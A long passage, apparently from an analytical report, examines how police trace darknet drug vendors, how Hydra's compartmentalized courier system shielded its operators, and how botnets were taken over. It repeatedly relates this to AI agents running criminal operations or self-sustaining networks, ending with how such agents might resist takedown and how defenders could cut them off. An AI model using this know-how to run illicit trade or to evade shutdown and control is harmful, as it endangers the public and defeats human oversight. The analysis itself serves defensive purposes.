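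So investigators had a suspect before they placed their first order. They used test purchases to prove that he was the vendor and that his parcels contained drugs. On 4 December they ordered 60 Xanax pills on Empire Market, paid in bitcoin and gave an address they controlled. The parcel arrived two days later. Investigators traced its tracking number to a self-service kiosk at a Sacramento post office. The sender had paid the postage there with a debit card, and security footage clearly showed Turrentine's face. A laboratory found that a pill contained a different sedative from the one in real Xanax.

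Agents repeated the exercise until they had 13 numbered parcels. They also bought a list of 1.4 billion email addresses and passwords for a dollar. The list came as a link, so it left no tracking number or footage.

The money also linked Turrentine to the drug sales. He sold bitcoin through a UK exchange, which sent the proceeds to his debit card, and he used the card to buy postage. Prosecutors treated this as money laundering because he was using drug money to pay for the next shipment.

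Investigators also followed him to the post office, where he mailed 33 parcels on one February morning. On 10 March 2020 they watched him post nine envelopes, then took them out of the mailbox. One contained the order they had placed the day before. They photographed the other eight and put them back in the mail, and did the same with seven more a week later.

Letting those envelopes go meant that drugs probably reached 15 customers. But stopping parcels could warn the vendor. In January the post office had withheld two, and a third had gone to its false return address, which belonged to a real cannabis shop. The shop's lawyer opened it, found what looked like LSD and called the authorities. CaliPlugMike told an undercover agent that there was nothing to worry about, but paused his sales and started using a different return address.

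In April 2020 CaliPlugMike disappeared from Empire Market with his customers' money. That November an inspector noticed a suspicious parcel on its way to Iowa. The recipient let officers open it and showed them that he had ordered it from "DatCubensisBoy" on DarkMarket, a drug market unrelated to the forum that Mularski had infiltrated. Two more test purchases arrived in packaging like CaliPlugMike's. Police closed DarkMarket in January 2021, which left the investigators unable to buy from him or find his new name.

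Investigators still knew where Turrentine lived, and Fitzpatrick applied for warrants in September 2021. Ten days later, agents arrested Turrentine and searched his house. They found a mushroom-growing operation and a computer he had been using to sell as "Fantasticfungi", according to the IRS's *Sacramento man indicted for drug distribution via the darknet* (2021).

Almost three years had passed since the Houston parcel. By late February 2020 a laboratory had confirmed that one test purchase contained MDMA, and that result alone would probably have supported a charge. Investigators may have wanted to build a stronger case or find his suppliers, but the wait left him free to sell for another year and a half. Some of the pills he sold as Adderall, a prescription stimulant, contained methamphetamine.

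### When the payment identifies the vendor

A test purchase also gives police a payment to trace, which is sometimes more useful than the parcel. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (Cramer, 2022) describes how an undercover FBI employee bought fake painkillers containing fentanyl from a vendor called MadHatterPharma in August 2020. Four more orders arrived by November. The tracking numbers led to five post offices in Connecticut and to 28 other parcels sent on the same days with the same return addresses. Police then knew roughly where the vendor was, but had not identified him.

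The bitcoin address for the first payment belonged to an account at Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Colby Kopp had opened it in his own name, with a photograph of himself. The packaging pointed to his helpers, because fingerprints on three of the five parcels matched two people who had been in telephone contact with him. Kopp pleaded guilty and faced at least five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

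Sometimes investigators have only the parcel to work from. Reason describes a test purchase from a vendor called HumboldtFarms that arrived in a parcel with nothing inside to identify the sender. But the parcel carried ordinary stamps, which are unusual for someone who posts in bulk, so an inspector asked staff at a post office in Glendale, California, to watch for more like it.

### How often police intercept parcels

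No good figure exists for the share of drug parcels that police intercept, because agencies count what they seize but nobody knows how many parcels get through. The Postal Inspection Service reported 2,149 seizures of methamphetamine, cocaine, synthetic opioids and heroin in the first five months of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. According to figures repeated by the Texas radio station KFYO, it made about 180 cocaine seizures a month from October 2024 to May 2025. The newer cocaine count works out at about 130 a month. The drop could mean less cocaine in the mail or fewer successful searches.

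Judging by weight, seizures seem to involve mostly bigger parcels than a typical darknet order. The 2,149 seizures averaged about 1.5 kilograms each, while Meds4U's 8,400 parcels contained an estimated 75 pounds of methamphetamine, or about four grams each. A vendor who posts a few grams at a time may therefore lose a much smaller share of parcels than a wholesaler, although one seizure can cover several parcels and weights vary widely around the averages.

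Many interceptions cannot lead to a prosecution. Under one programme, inspectors remove suspected marijuana parcels from the mail as abandoned property and may not use the contents as evidence. The USPS Office of Inspector General found that this programme had collected 95,491 pounds of drugs, 98 per cent of it marijuana.

There is also no good figure for how many vendor arrests begin with an intercepted parcel. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) counts 2,034 drug-trafficking arrests in that fiscal year but does not separate darknet vendors from other traffickers or record how the cases started. Individual prosecutions started in different ways. The Meds4U case began with a parcel, and the MadHatterPharma case began with an FBI review of the vendor's sales page. According to a complaint published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2017), agents began investigating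 a vendor called ETIKING after a woman in Florida died of an overdose and her fiancé, who had survived, told them where he had bought the drugs.

Even a single case can be hard to classify. According to the IRS announcement, investigators became aware of Turrentine through the Houston parcel, but Fitzpatrick writes that a Homeland Security agent had identified him as a possible vendor seven months earlier. Prosecutors also choose which cases to publicise, so counting their press releases would not settle the question.

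### Why the trail rarely reaches the market's operator

This method removes vendors one at a time, and some last for years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a group in the Los Angeles area sold cocaine, methamphetamine and other drugs on darknet markets from September 2018 to February 2025. Vendors also sell on several markets at once. One called Narco710 sold on at least nine, and his arrest removed a seller from each but left them all open. In some countries, sellers have largely replaced the post with dead drops.

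An arrested vendor can usually lead police to the people he deals with directly. CaliPlugMike named several of his suppliers on his sales pages, and he seems to have supplied another vendor in San Diego. These links lead to other people in the supply chain, not to the market's operator. Police who take over a vendor's account can write to the market's staff, but they will normally know them only by screen name.

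Testimony often has the same limitation. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (McCoy, 2023) describes the investigation of TrustedTraphouse, a vendor active on more than a dozen markets. After seven successful test purchases, the FBI arrested two men from Phoenix. In the men's household rubbish, investigators had found a notebook listing customers, at least 12 of whom matched postage records for the date on the page. A member of the group then cooperated, but the person he named packed orders at night and was paid in fentanyl. She received five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Darknet Fentanyl Vendors Sentenced to Over 20 Years in Prison*.

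Police could film a packer hired by an AI agent, as they filmed Turrentine. But Turrentine had worked in the house of one of the men in charge, while a packer instructed by software might know only a chat account and where the drugs came from.

In *Criminal Complaint*, Dial (2019) sets out the case against an alleged moderator of Wall Street Market, which had about 5,400 vendors. In July 2017 he had applied for a job at Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly running. They asked for a postal address so they could send him a security device. He hesitated, then gave an address in Brazil and said that a man called Marcos Paulo would collect the package for him. Records linked the address to a man with that name, and Dial concluded that this man was the moderator.

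## Hydra: couriers who could not identify their employers

Hydra was a Russian-language darknet market that opened in 2015. Most of its sellers hired couriers to hide drugs in dead drops, such as under a tree in a park or behind a drainpipe, instead of using the post. Each buyer then received the coordinates and a photograph of the spot. Thousands of couriers carried drugs through Russian cities. Police caught many of them and courts gave them long sentences, but the market stayed open until German police seized its servers in April 2022.

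For *Breaking Klad*, Daly and Shortis (2024) interviewed couriers, shop owners, lawyers and journalists about how the system worked. Several interviewees were by then working for Hydra's successors, which operate in much the same way, so details such as wages may differ from those under Hydra.

### The size of the workforce

When Hydra closed, it had about 19,000 vendor accounts and 17 million customer accounts. Many of the customer accounts were probably duplicates, since Russia has only about 144 million people. The market had received about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency since 2015, according to the IRS's *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown* (2022). Daly and Shortis put its revenue for 2021 alone at $1.7 billion, about nine times Dream Market's lifetime revenue.

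The best measure of the delivery work is a count by Goonetilleke, Knorre and Kuriksha, which Daly and Shortis cite. In April 2020, Hydra's shops advertised more than 417,000 hidden packages in over 1,100 cities, towns and villages, including 78,000 in greater Moscow. Nearly a third contained mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant that is cheap to make. Russian shops had learned to hide packages in bulk and then sell the locations, so the adverts indicate how many packages were waiting to be collected, rather than how many were sold. Daly and Shortis treat the total as roughly a month's deliveries.

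One former courier made 10 to 15 drops a day. If every courier had worked at that pace five days a week, fewer than 2,000 couriers could have placed all 417,000 packages in a month. But Daly and Shortis write that Hydra's shops employed tens of thousands of couriers and online staff. Both figures could be right if most couriers worked part-time or left soon after starting. A shop owner with 40 couriers said that only one of the people who had worked for him a year earlier still did.

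Couriers were also expensive. By 2024 they earned about 800 roubles ($8.50) per drop. Shops paid about 700,000 roubles for a kilogram of mephedrone, or 700 roubles a gram, and sold it for as little as 2,300 roubles a gram in big cities and up to 6,000 in Siberia. For a one-gram package in a big city, the courier could cost more than the drug. These figures come from different people, so the comparison is rough. An AI agent running such a shop might save the wages of its online staff, but it would still have to pay the couriers.

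### What each person knew

Several people handled a package before a buyer dug it up. The table shows the work in a typical large shop. People in the Russian trade call a shop's customer-service staff "operators", although these staff don't run the market or even the shop.

| Role | Work | Contact with others |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Makes synthetic drugs or grows cannabis | Sells to a shop and passes the goods to a carrier |
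| Carrier | Moves large quantities between regions | Collects from producers and supplies wholesalers |
| Wholesaler | Stores drugs in a rented home or garage and buries "master stashes" for couriers | Carriers and the shop's online staff |
| Shop operator | Tells couriers where the master stashes are and deals with customers' complaints | Couriers, wholesalers, buyers and the owner, all online |
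| Courier | Divides a master stash into small packages, hides them and uploads the locations | The shop operator, online |
| Buyer | Pays in cryptocurrency and collects the package | The shop's account |
| Shop owner | Controls the money, the supply and the hiring | Senior staff, suppliers and the market, mostly online |

Niko Vorobyov, a Russian writer who had bought drugs on Hydra, says in The Record's *What comes after Hydra, the darknet marketplace that changed everything?* that the aim was to isolate every stage of the supply chain from the next. He says the customer did not know the courier, the courier did not know the boss, and the boss did not know the supplier.

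Most of the people in the table worked for a shop that paid Hydra rent and commission, so, as with vendors who use the post, tracing a package did not lead to the market itself. Коммерсантъ's *В Прикамье возможного основателя Hydra предложили приговорить к 18 годам* (2026) reports that, according to Russian investigators, Hydra had its own staff in 15 divisions, including finance, IT, security and personnel.

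Police could watch dead drops, because somebody has to collect each package. But the collector is usually closer to the customer than the person who left it. Officers who find a small package can wait for a buyer, and officers who find a master stash can wait for a courier. To catch the wholesaler, they have to know where the next stash will be before he buries it. Carriers are therefore more useful to police, because they work near the top of the delivery chain and, after arresting one, police can use his drops to catch the staff further down.

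An undercover officer who got a job as a courier would have learned little more than an arrested courier could have told him.

### Deposits, passports and beatings

A shop owner who has never met his couriers needs a way to stop them stealing the drugs. Most shops asked new couriers for a small deposit. Those who couldn't afford it could send photographs of their identity documents instead. Wholesalers and carriers, who handled larger quantities, had to put down much larger deposits. A courier in Kyrgyzstan, where similar markets operate, said that when a customer could not find a package, the shop took the loss out of the courier's wages.

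For buyers, Hydra used escrow and customer reviews, as Western markets do. It also fined unreliable vendors and gave others "trusted seller" status, and none of these measures required participants to know or like one another.

Shops could find couriers who had sent them identity documents, but the couriers could not identify the people who ran the shops. Shops hired enforcers, known as "sportsmen", to punish couriers they suspected of stealing. A former shop operator told Daly and Shortis that he had helped the enforcers find people "using passport details and certain services". The enforcers could also send a courier to a supposed master stash and wait for him there. They beat or tortured couriers, at least one of whom died of his injuries. They filmed the attacks, and some Telegram channels have up to 2,000 of these videos.

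Daly and Shortis have found nothing comparable on Western darknet markets, whose defenders often argue that online trade makes drug dealing less violent. Delivery probably explains much of the difference. A shop with dozens of couriers gives each of them drugs worth far more than a day's pay and can't take a thief to court, while a vendor who posts his own parcels has no employees to rob him.

The enforcers also risked arrest. In 2023 police in Belarus arrested 14 of them, aged 17 to 25, who had allegedly attacked couriers for a large online shop. The shop's owners had given them the couriers' passport details. Neither the enforcers nor the couriers knew who ran the shop, so arresting members of either group did not make the owners easier to identify.

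### Who went to prison

A lawyer who represents people accused of drug offences said most of the couriers he meets are between 18 and 25. A criminologist put the usual range at 16 to 23. Many couriers had bought from the shops before working for them, and they wanted money for debts, drugs, a phone or a place of their own.

Russian law treats 2.5 grams of heroin or one gram of amphetamine as a "large" amount, so a courier with a few packages could face a long sentence. Terms of five to ten years are common. One courier caught at 18 got 13 years. Arseny Levinson, who runs a legal aid service, calculated from government statistics that more than half the people convicted of drug trafficking in Russia are aged 18 to 25. Courts jailed 3,605 teenagers for drug offences between 2013 and 2020. These statistics cover all drug cases and don't list couriers separately.

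The owners fared much better. One estimated that police break up five or six online shops a year and "the owners are almost never arrested". He can't have known about every case, but even several times his figure would be a tiny share of the shops. Daly and Shortis counted more than 5,000 on just two of the later markets.

Police did reach some large suppliers. Stanislav Moiseyev was one of the leaders of XTC, a major vendor on Hydra, and his case went to court in 2021, while the market was still open. A court sentenced him to life in December 2024. Fifteen accomplices got between 8 and 23 years, according to The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace* (2024). A later ruling cut his own sentence to 23 years. (Many news outlets called him the founder of Hydra. Meduza's *Alexey Baykov, co-founder of Hydra, the world’s largest online drug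 market* (2026) traces the mistake to the court's press office.)

In November 2026 the supreme court of Tatarstan, a Russian region, sentenced 13 more people who had worked through Hydra to between 11 and 20 years. Татар-информ's *Суд вынес приговор татарстанским участникам крупной даркнет-наркоплощадки Hydra* (2026) reports that police had found four laboratories and a store with 80 kilograms of finished drugs. Compartmentalization did not always stop investigators from reaching people beyond the couriers, but it was much more effective at keeping them away from the market, which could lose a big supplier and continue with the others.

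### Good compartmentalization or poor policing?

Arresting couriers achieved so little because of how Hydra was structured. A courier's main contact was a chat account, which its owner could abandon as soon as the courier stopped replying. To reach a shop's owner, police would also have had to arrest a shop operator or a wholesaler before news of the first arrest spread.

Russian police also had little reason to look for the couriers' employers. Their superiors set targets for arrests, and couriers were easy to find. Some officers waited on the edge of a city for people carrying shovels. An officer with a monthly target gains more from arresting several couriers than from one investigation that may take years and fail. Daly and Shortis cite growing evidence that the targets also pushed officials to misreport the amount of drugs in a case so that it qualified for a longer sentence.

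Corruption clearly played some part. A former shop operator said his shop had bribed police to release one of its best couriers, and in June 2024 a senior anti-drug detective was under arrest over bribes from a local dealer. But these cases are evidence that bribes protected couriers and dealers, not that anyone was paid to leave Hydra alone. The most serious allegation is anonymous. Shortly before a court sentenced Alexey Baykov, one of Hydra's founders, somebody posted confidential records from his case on the darknet and accused him of paying officers 600 million roubles in bribes.

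Russia may also have been unable to act against the markets. A journalist told Daly and Shortis that Russia lacked the technology to investigate sites on Tor, and that the markets' servers and key staff were probably abroad. Russia's poor relations with the West would have made a joint operation difficult. A lawyer was less sympathetic, saying he knew an investigator in the Interior Ministry's cybercrime unit whom nobody had ever asked to help with a darknet drug case.

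The journalist was right about the servers but apparently wrong about Hydra's staff. Police arrested Baykov in spring 2024 at his home in Sadovye Kvartaly, a Moscow residential complex where the wife of Alexey Kornienko, another alleged founder, also owned a home. Kornienko left Russia two years after Hydra closed (Прокина, 2026, *Наркомаркетплейсом «Гидра» могли управлять продавец мебели и бывший сотрудник мэрии*). If the two men also lived in Moscow while the market was running, as seems likely, Russian police could have arrested them without help from abroad.

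The suspects' addresses also suggest that the people at the top did not keep the separation from each other that protected them from everyone else. A third suspect, whom investigators accuse of turning Hydra's cryptocurrency into cash, was registered in the same building outside Moscow as Baykov's partner. Investigators who found one of them might have found the others quickly.

Lack of effort therefore seems to explain more of Hydra's long life than compartmentalization does. Compartmentalization kept police from tracing the operators through the couriers, but police could still look for the servers or follow the money, which is how Western police reached most of the operators they caught. However, American and European agencies had the skills and the motivation to close Hydra, by far the largest darknet market in the world, and still took until 2022 to do it, which is a good reason to doubt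 this explanation. German police called the technical investigation "extremely complex", so Hydra's administrators must have hidden the market fairly well.

To a courier, the shop operator could have been a computer program. An AI agent could send the same coordinates, hold the same deposit and demand the same photograph of a passport, so police would have to look for its servers and money, as German police did with Hydra.

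### The server seizure

American and German authorities announced Hydra's shutdown on 5 April 2022. German police had taken control of 55 servers and seized bitcoin worth about $25 million, roughly what Hydra received every five days in 2021. They made no arrests.

On the same day, American prosecutors announced charges against Dmitry Pavlov, accusing him of administering the servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Olegovich Pavlov*, describes him as a Russian citizen living in Russia, where American authorities could not arrest him. Moscow police arrested him a week later. Hydra's own leaders stayed free for at least two more years.

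Baykov's arrest in 2024 may have depended on evidence from the seizure, but his trial was closed to the public. He admitted everything and made a deal with investigators. The trial took place in Perm, where couriers had hidden many of the packages in the case. On 17 November 2026 the court convicted him of creating a criminal organisation, laundering money and assisting more than 500 drug offences. He got 10 years, although the prosecutor had asked for 18. The court also confiscated property worth a billion roubles, according to Lenta.ru's *Создатель крупнейшего наркомаркетплейса перестал быть миллиардером* (2026).

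All 13 people sentenced in Tatarstan two weeks earlier received longer terms than Baykov, and so did the 18-year-old courier. This is probably partly because Baykov had information to offer. He knew the other leaders, and by Коммерсантъ's count three suspects are still wanted abroad. A courier can hardly make such a deal, because he knows nobody worth naming. Compartmentalization encouraged couriers to think the job was safe, but it also left them with nothing to trade when police caught them.

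### The markets that replaced Hydra

At first, no single site replaced Hydra. Three or four competed for its customers, and some dealers in small towns went back to selling in person. Vorobyov expected a full replacement to take a while because Hydra's staff, who included doctors and lawyers, did not know each other in real life and would have to find each other again online. Not knowing each other had protected them from the police, but if he was right, it also made it harder for them to regroup.

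It did not delay them for long. In 2023 Russian darknet markets took about $1.5 billion, according to estimates that Daly and Shortis obtained from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. That was 95 per cent of the world total, and not far below Hydra's figure for 2021. Western markets together took about $80 million. The largest Russian market was Mega, with 36 per cent of the world total, followed by Kraken with 27 per cent, Blacksprut with 17 and OMG! OMG! with 10. Former Hydra staff are believed to run Kraken.

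The new markets attack each other's websites and advertise much more openly than Hydra did. In December 2023 somebody left a bus covered in Kraken's logo across two lanes near the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, blocking the road for an hour. As of late 2024, Russian police had not closed any of the four markets.

Shops could move more easily than the market's own staff because they already had their suppliers and couriers. The owner with 40 couriers started on Hydra, sold through Telegram after it closed, and then opened a shop on Kraken. He told Daly and Shortis that he now spends hardly any time on management and has "no problems with the law".

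## Botnets: operators arrested, and operators out of reach

German police closed Hydra by seizing its servers, without arresting anyone. Police and security companies have often had to do the same with botnets, networks of infected computers that somebody controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Many botnet operators live in Russia, where Western police cannot arrest them. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords, flood websites with traffic and install ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The infected machines do most of this work automatically, so a botnet comes closer to running without people than a drug market does.

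### How commands reach the machines

In the simplest botnets, infected computers get instructions by regularly contacting a central server that the operator controls. Police can seize that server or have the hosting company disconnect it. If they can operate it themselves, they may also be able to send commands to the infected computers. Operators often keep spare servers in several countries, so police have to seize them all at about the same time.

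In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass commands to each other. Each one keeps a list of other infected machines, its peers, and regularly exchanges lists with them. Disconnecting one machine achieves little because thousands of others can do its job. Defenders instead join the network and spread false lists, a technique called peer-list poisoning. Once a computer's list contains only the defenders' addresses, the operator can no longer reach that computer. The computer then contacts a sinkhole, a server that sends it no criminal commands but records its internet address so that the internet provider can warn the victim.

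Many botnets also have backup domain names, which the malware tries when its usual contacts fail. Some programs contain a few fixed names. Others calculate new ones from a formula, and the operator only has to register one of them in time to regain control. Defenders who work out the formula can predict the names and ask the registries, which manage endings such as .com, to block or redirect them. This requires registries and courts to cooperate, sometimes in several countries.

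### Mirai: convictions, but no end to the code

Mirai spread in 2016 through security cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. At its peak, it had infected about 600,000 devices, which received commands from central servers.

Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai. Jha published the source code on a hackers' forum in September 2016 under the name "Anna-senpai", probably so that having a copy would no longer incriminate him. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose website Mirai had attacked, named Jha the following January, partly because the programming skills Anna-senpai had listed on a forum resembled those on Jha's professional profile. The FBI's office in Anchorage, Alaska, was building a separate case.

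All three men pleaded guilty in 2017. They then helped the FBI with other cybercrime investigations, and in 2018 a judge sentenced them to probation and community service instead of prison.

By then other people were running their own versions of Mirai. In November 2016 one version disrupted the internet connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers while trying to infect their routers. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, but Mirai can reinfect it if the password stays the same. New operators each set up their own servers, so no single seizure could stop every version. Botnets of this kind are still common. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four that had together compromised more than three million connected devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

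### Kelihos: an arrest and a takeover in the same week

Kelihos was a peer-to-peer botnet that mainly sent spam. Its operator, Peter Levashov, had been running botnets since the late 1990s. American prosecutors had charged him under his real name in 2009 over an earlier botnet, Storm, but dropped that case in 2014 because they could not arrest him.

The evidence that he also ran Kelihos is in Peterson's *Application for a Search Warrant*, a 2017 affidavit by an agent in the FBI's Anchorage office. Investigators abroad had given the FBI live data from a server that helped run the botnet. Levashov also sent some of his own internet traffic through that server, including thousands of logins to a personal email account. A website that appeared to belong to a school in St Petersburg listed that email address with his name and date of birth, and Apple had an account for him under the same address.

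His business also left evidence. He advertised on criminal forums as "Peter Severa" and charged, per million messages, $200 for ordinary spam, $300 for fake job offers and $500 for scams. In March 2017 somebody working with the investigators ordered a mailing from him. The payment account that Severa supplied had a login from the same internet address as Levashov's Apple account.

The operator of the Kelihos botnet relied on between ten and twenty "affiliates", whom he paid for every thousand computers they infected, with higher rates for American ones. Kelihos could send fake job offers automatically, but the criminals behind the offers still needed the people they recruited to pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, often without realising what they were doing.

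Spanish police arrested Levashov on 7 April 2017 while he was on holiday in Barcelona (Courthouse News). The FBI had begun taking over the botnet the day before. It sent the infected computers false peer lists, which they passed on to each other. About a tenth of the machines accepted direct connections from the internet and relayed messages to the rest. The FBI had permission to block contact with these relays if necessary. A court also ordered registries to redirect three backup domains, which the botnet's administrators called "Golden Parachutes". The warrant relied on a recent change to the rules for searching computers remotely (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*).

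Peterson reported that the vast majority of the infected computers were soon contacting only the government's servers. The sinkhole counted 52,755 of them in mid-April and 35,909 at a later check. Internet providers were helping victims remove the malware, which may explain some of the drop, but the count also depended on how many computers were switched on.

Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018 (the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Peter Levashov*). Prosecutors wanted at least 12 years, but the judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served (The Record's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served*).

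The arrest probably mattered more than the short prison sentence suggests. CrowdStrike, which helped with the takeover, describes the 2017 version as the fifth generation of Kelihos in *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*. After each earlier takedown, Levashov was free to rebuild the botnet, and it returned in a more robust form. No sixth generation is known to have appeared after his arrest. But the last takeover may also have been more thorough, and its effect can't be separated from that of the arrest because both happened in the same week.

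### GameOver Zeus: a takeover without an arrest

GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, stole banking passwords that its operators used to send victims' money to accounts abroad. By 2014 researchers estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million. It also spread the Cryptolocker ransomware.

In June 2014 American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from the Russian town of Anapa, as an administrator of the Gameover Zeus botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* links him to several online names, including "Slavik". WIRED later reported that investigators connected an email address used to run the gang's websites to social media accounts in his real name.

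Bogachev was still free when the charges were announced (Kopytoff, 2014). The FBI later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but he is not known to have been caught.

The defenders therefore had to break a network whose operator could fight back. According to CrowdStrike, they attacked three parts of it at once. They worked out the formula for the backup domains and made two long lists of future names, one for Russia's .ru ending and one for the others, so that the names would lead to sinkholes. They spread a peer list that kept the operator from adding new machines of his own. They also disrupted his servers, because he might have been able to undo the other changes in the first few hours.

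About a month later, all or nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with the court-approved substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31 per cent, and the criminals could no longer use the malware on the rest. Cryptolocker could not encrypt files on newly infected computers because it could not reach its servers.

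Somebody released a modified version of GameOver Zeus within weeks of the takeover. It relied on generated domains instead of the peer-to-peer network, and it never came close to the original's size. So the takeover did lasting damage to this botnet, even though the accused operator remained free and kept his skills and presumably much of the money.

### Emotet: cleaned from the machines, then rebuilt

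Emotet spread through malicious email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. It ran on several hundred servers arranged in layers. In January 2021, police in eight countries jointly took control of them. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands.

Ukrainian police searched homes and identified two people they accused of maintaining the Emotet network, but they did not catch whoever was in charge. In 2024 European police were still appealing for information about a person called "Odd", whom they believed to be behind Emotet.

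Police intervened more directly on victims' machines with Emotet than they had with Kelihos or GameOver Zeus. Emotet regularly downloaded updates from its servers, so German police used those servers to distribute their own update. This update stopped Emotet from communicating with its operators and was set to remove it from the machines on 25 April 2021.

Emotet returned in November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot, another botnet that Emotet had helped distribute before the takedown, began downloading a new version of Emotet. It soon started sending spam again. The clean-up had emptied the old network, but the people who knew how to build one were still free, and their business partners could supply new victims.

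Something similar happened with Qakbot. American and European authorities took over the botnet in 2023 and deleted the malware from victims' computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. When prosecutors later indicted its alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, an FBI official said Gallyamov had found other ways to supply his malware to ransomware gangs (U.S. Department of Justice).

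### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is an international campaign against the malware that gives criminals, especially ransomware gangs, their first access to a computer. Every few months, police target several malware suppliers at once rather than concentrating on one botnet.

The table gives the results announced for each main phase. The May 2024 figures are Europol's. The May 2025 figures come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and Riehle (2025), and the November 2025 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. The 2026 figures come from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

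| Phase | Some of the targets | Servers | Domains | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Smokeloader, TrickBot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot | About 300 | 650 | Arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | No arrests reported |
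| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | No arrests reported |

Altogether, police took down about 2,000 servers and announced five arrests. The number of arrests understates their efforts to pursue people, since they also questioned Smokeloader customers between phases. In the latest phase, Dutch police took further steps to investigate those they consider mainly responsible for Gootloader (Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026)). Most of the 20 people named in the 2025 warrants were presumably out of reach. Police put several suspects on the EU's most-wanted list, which may discourage them from travelling and could lead to an arrest like Levashov's if they travel anyway.

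Some of the malware came back. American prosecutors had charged 16 people over DanaBot, but it had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Police seized StealC servers in June 2026 and found 102 more to dismantle that November. They may have missed some of these in June, but either way the first seizures did not shut StealC down. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) likewise found that three botnets moved or carried on after takedown attempts in 2015.

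Operators can rent new servers quickly, so the number of servers taken down is a poor guide to how long an operation will be out of action. Police may still make the business less profitable by forcing operators to keep rebuilding. They also recover stolen data during the phases. In November 2026 investigators identified credentials belonging to 6.4 million victims, who can now change their passwords.

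### Sality: two decades without an identified operator

Sality ran from 2003 until defenders took it over on 31 August 2026. It began as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people shared them, so the operator did not have to send emails or pay affiliates to infect new machines. It later became a peer-to-peer botnet, and at its peak it gave the operator access to as many as one million computers, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). About 15,000 were still infected at the time of the takeover.

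*Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities made no arrests and have not named the botnet's operator. CrowdStrike, which carried out the takeover, places him or his group in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. It estimates that the botnet's main program for the past eight years stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, enough to support one person with few expenses.

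Levashov had to advertise, pay affiliates and answer customers, and investigators used one of those conversations as evidence. Sality's operator needed much less contact with other people, which may explain why nobody has publicly identified him. But police also had less reason to look for someone who stole so little, and he was apparently in Russia.

His network had a weakness he could not repair. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), Sality accepted any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly as a genuine peer. Every 40 minutes, each infected computer checked whether the peers on its list were still online. The defenders interfered with these checks so that the real peers dropped off the lists, then put sinkholes in their place. Most of the infected computers were behind firewalls and could not be contacted directly, so the defenders had to wait for them to contact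 a sinkhole. Police also seized domains from which the machines could have downloaded new malware.

The operator could not fix the flaw by releasing a better version, because the new version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the network.

### What this means for software without an owner

In the Kelihos, GameOver Zeus, Emotet and Sality takeovers, defenders found something they could seize or imitate that all or most of the machines relied on: a set of servers for Emotet and the peer lists for the other three, along with backup domains. These networks were too large to dismantle by removing one infected machine at a time. Mirai had no such common point once its code was public and many people were running separate networks.

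Adding more ways to send commands does not always remove the weakness. Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers, had four, including the titles of Google Calendar events and messages on the Solana blockchain, which nobody can delete. In May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four at once (CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026)). CrowdStrike does not explain how it dealt with the blockchain, but the messages there only gave infected machines the location of a server, which defenders can still take offline.

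None of these operations needed an arrest to stop the machines from following commands, so the lack of an owner would not by itself protect a network of AI agents. Courts can also approve such measures without a defendant in custody. If copies of an agent shared a model provider, cloud host or wallet, cutting off access to it could stop many of them at once. It would also help that the agents had no operators outside the network to rebuild it, as Emotet had.

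Most of these takeovers worked by cutting machines off from the person who gave them orders. Without orders, a bot can do little that is new, although malware already on the machine may keep running, as it does on computers infected with Sality. A capable AI agent, however, could decide for itself what to do next. Poisoning an agent's list of peers might stop its copies from coordinating, but each could carry on alone. Defenders would have to take away something the agent needs to run, such as computing power or access to a model.

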